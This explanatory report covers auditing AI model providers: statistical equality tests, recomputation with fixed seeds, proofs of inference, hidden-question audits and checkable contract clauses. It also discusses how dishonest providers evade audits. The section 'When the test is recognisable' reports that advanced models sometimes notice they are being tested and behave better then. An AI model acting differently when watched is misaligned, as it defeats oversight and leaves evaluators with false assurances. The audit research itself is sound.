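The risk is greater when a customer buys through an unofficial reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services mentioned in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (each one reseller's version of one model) at three of the services by comparing the answers with those typical of different models. Eleven failed the identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official service. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5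 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. A reseller could also switch models after an endpoint had passed the check.

### Comparing samples of answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model has changed. An auditor has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service. For each prompt, they count the positions at which two answers have the same token, and calculate

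*D* = average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the service's set − 2 × average matches between the sets.

If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages should be about equal, so *D* should be close to zero. Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers match at 14, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at 11. Then *D* = 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates *D*.

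Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a fragment of Wikipedia, and collected ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for quantised and watermarked models. It could also detect when a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, even though the prompts were from Wikipedia, which suggests that a provider can't easily retrain a model for one task without affecting its other answers.

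In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights. At the 1 percent significance level they used, they would expect fewer than one to be flagged by chance. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang, who worked on the study, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

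A flag doesn't show why the answers differ. The cause could be quantisation, a software fault or an undisclosed setting. With a closed model, the customer also has no trusted copy to compare with. The customer can save a few hundred answers on the day it accepts the model and compare later answers with those. This can reveal a change, but not whether the provider was serving the right model that day.

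A dishonest provider can also make the test much weaker by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for a share *s* of its answers, the expected value of *D* is *s*<sup>2</sup> times its value under complete substitution, because *D* is a squared distance. With *s* = 0.2, the expected value is 4 percent as large, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution equally well. When Cai and colleagues took 20 percent of the answers from a quantised model, the test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

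Other text-only tests did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish original models from quantised ones, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, the same as guessing. Exam questions also reveal little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge benchmark, and its quantised version scored 77.8 percent. The probabilities a model assigns to its words are stronger evidence, but several large providers, including Anthropic, did not return them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

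A useful test should also ignore changes that the contract permits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78 percent of substitutions but only 8 percent of small changes to the setting that controls randomness. It also flagged 61 percent of changes to how much the same model reasoned before answering. A customer who pays for thorough reasoning would want to know about these changes, so the contract should specify whether the provider may make them.

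### Repeating the computation

An auditor who has the model's weights can check individual answers instead of averages. But rerunning the model usually doesn't reproduce an answer exactly, because of the rounding differences that also affect training. In one experiment, a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers when it received the same input 1,000 times with its random choices switched off.

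*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by fixing the random numbers. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed that produced the random numbers can calculate which token the provider's software should have picked.

Suppose the auditor calculates scores of 5.0 for "cat" and 4.6 for "dog", and the seed adds 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the answer should be "dog". If the provider returned "cat", the difference is 0.3. Rounding may explain an occasional tiny difference, but not many large ones, so the auditor averages the differences over many tokens.

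In experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. The provider doesn't have to do any extra computation. Customers can already use the method on open models by switching off random sampling, which removes the need for a seed. With a closed model, only an auditor that the provider trusts with the weights, the seed and the full prompt could use it.

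This kind of check could also help an honest provider find its own mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and made obvious errors in code. Proof that the right weights were in use would not have revealed the fault, which was in the software that chose the tokens.

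### Proving which model answered

For closed models, the provider can publish a commitment to the weights and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced such a system, FlashProve, in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) put the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Maverick* (2026) cites 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to check the proof. The model was a version of Llama 4 with about 400 billion weights. Such proofs therefore now work on large models, but they take too much computation to attach to every answer.

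Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that FlashProve checks only one token by default, doesn't check random choices, and accepts an answer that the provider cut short. Solberg's system proves the whole answer, including the random choices and the decision to stop. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open models.

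Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. On a standard text collection, the first-choice token from Sable's whole-number version matched the ordinary model's only 86.3 percent of the time. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to customers, or the proof would apply to a different model from the one customers use.

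*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the ordinary model unchanged and proving a random selection of its calculations to within a rounding tolerance. By default, the system makes enough random checks to catch a provider that gets at least half of the work wrong, including one that sends the whole request to a cheaper model. But a provider that cheats on just under half of the computation is within the permitted limit. Lowering the limit to 10 percent would require about 6.6 times as many checks. Even with a weaker guarantee than the default, proving an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds on a GPU.

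Methods that need less computation require different assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces some cryptographic guarantees with an assumption about how the internal values of different models differ. Committing to a calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove one on a model with seven billion weights.

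Trusted execution environments are the most practical option for a busy service. Cai and colleagues found that running a small Llama model in one reduced the output by less than 3 percent when the service handled 64 requests at once. However, Ansari lists subverting the attestation as one way a dishonest operator could cheat. Attestation also wouldn't have revealed the fault at Anthropic unless somebody had noticed it in the code.

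### How much a clean test proves

A customer may not care which model is running as long as it does the job. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 test requests and finds no failures. The calculation is the same as for random checks of a training record. If the model fails independently with probability *p* on each of *n* requests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is given by

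(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. A service that handles ten million requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. To lower that limit to ten failures a day, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. An auditor who writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times has 3,000 requests, but if the model handles every version of a question the same way, the requests count as only 30 tests and the limit is about 10 percent.

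A bigger problem is that tests may not resemble real use. Suppose customers send 10 million requests a day, and 1 percent are in a language that the auditor didn't test. If the model fails on a fifth of those, it fails 20,000 times a day. The auditor could run a million tests in other languages and never discover these failures. The best tests are therefore a random sample of the customer's requests, which the customer may have to keep confidential.

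### When the test is recognisable

Even realistic requests can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when tested. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they appeared to believe they were being tested. How often this happens depends on the model and the test, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If a model does behave differently when tested, the 3/*n* limit applies only to its behaviour under test.

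A provider can recognise tests too. It could keep a list of well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case outside language models. According to a Reuters report, Meta tracked the terms that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for fraudulent advertisements. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, so the regulators saw fewer than a systematic check would have revealed.

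An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by sending them from ordinary accounts, at ordinary times, mixed with real requests. But some audits need the provider's cooperation, so the provider knows a test is under way.

### Audits that hide the questions

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to keep such a provider from knowing which answers count. They apply it to fairness, measured as the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a favourable answer. If an audit uses 400 cases, 200 from each group, the provider can reduce the difference by one percentage point by changing just two answers. Their audit works as follows:

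1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases.
2. The provider records the model's answer to every case and publishes a commitment to the answers.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and retrieves those answers without revealing which ones it picked.

The last step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the recorded answers are 5, 8 and 3, and the auditor wants the second. The auditor sends the list 0, 1, 0 in encrypted form. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching entry and adds the results, giving 5 × 0 + 8 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 8. Because of the encryption, the provider can do this without being able to read the list or the result, which only the auditor can decrypt. One retrieval from a 128-megabyte database took about 28 milliseconds.

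The provider now has to falsify answers throughout the large set to be confident of passing. To catch it, the auditor includes some cases whose true answers it already knows, for example from using the public service. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a provider that hides half of its unfairness when the auditor has 50 such cases:

| Data | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden audit |
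|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hidden audit roughly doubles the chance of detection in the two harder cases, but the chance remains below 3 percent for hate speech, where one group is very small and there is little unfairness to hide. These figures may also be optimistic, because the formula gives a number of false answers sufficient to pass with a chosen probability, and a clever provider might need fewer.

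The provider still knows the full set of cases and can prepare answers for all of them. If the set doesn't resemble real use, passing is weak evidence of how the model behaves for customers. The experiments used simple yes-or-no classifiers. A language model can give two different answers to the same question even when the provider is honest, so a mismatch with a known answer would be weaker evidence of cheating. Hiding the auditor's choice also doesn't prevent the model from detecting that the whole set looks like a test.

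### Writing a promise that somebody can check

Developers also change how they want their models to behave, which OpenAI sets out in its published Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced on October 29, 2026, that it had reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and minimising harm, and had added some sections and retired others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in practice. Even so, a contract that requires a model to "follow the Model Spec" would leave it unclear whether the old or the new text applies.

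Naming the new version wouldn't be enough either. Citing Reuters, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reported OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully meet it. A customer therefore needs a contract that names a version of the model, a test and a tolerance. The following clause has none of these:

> The Provider will maintain the quality and safety of the Model throughout the term and will operate it in line with its published principles.

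Two reasonable people could look at the same thousand answers and disagree about whether the provider had kept this promise. Now suppose that an insurer uses a model to sort letters by department, and that the model got 1 percent of them wrong when the insurer accepted it. The insurer could ask for this clause:

> Throughout 2027, the Provider will use version 4.1 of the Model with the settings in Schedule A, and will give 60 days' notice before changing either. Each month, the Auditor will choose 3,000 of the previous month's letters at random and submit them through an ordinary account. The Provider is in breach if the Model sends more than 45 of these letters to a department other than the one the Customer's staff chose beforehand.

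If the error rate is still 1 percent, the auditor should find about 30 errors, and the chance of finding more than 45 is about 0.4 percent. If the rate has doubled to 2 percent, the auditor will find more than 45 about 97 percent of the time. Over twelve monthly tests, a provider whose model hasn't changed has about a 4 percent chance of failing at least once, so the parties might agree to repeat a failed test on new letters before anyone claims damages.

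The promise to use version 4.1 is harder to check than the promise about errors. Without attestation or a proof, the insurer can only compare new answers with ones it saved at the start. The letters may become harder to sort, which would raise the error rate even if the model stayed the same. The clause could require the provider to keep version 4.1 available to the auditor, along with the letters and answers from the first month. If the error rate rises but the model still sorts the old letters as well as before, the new letters are the more likely cause.
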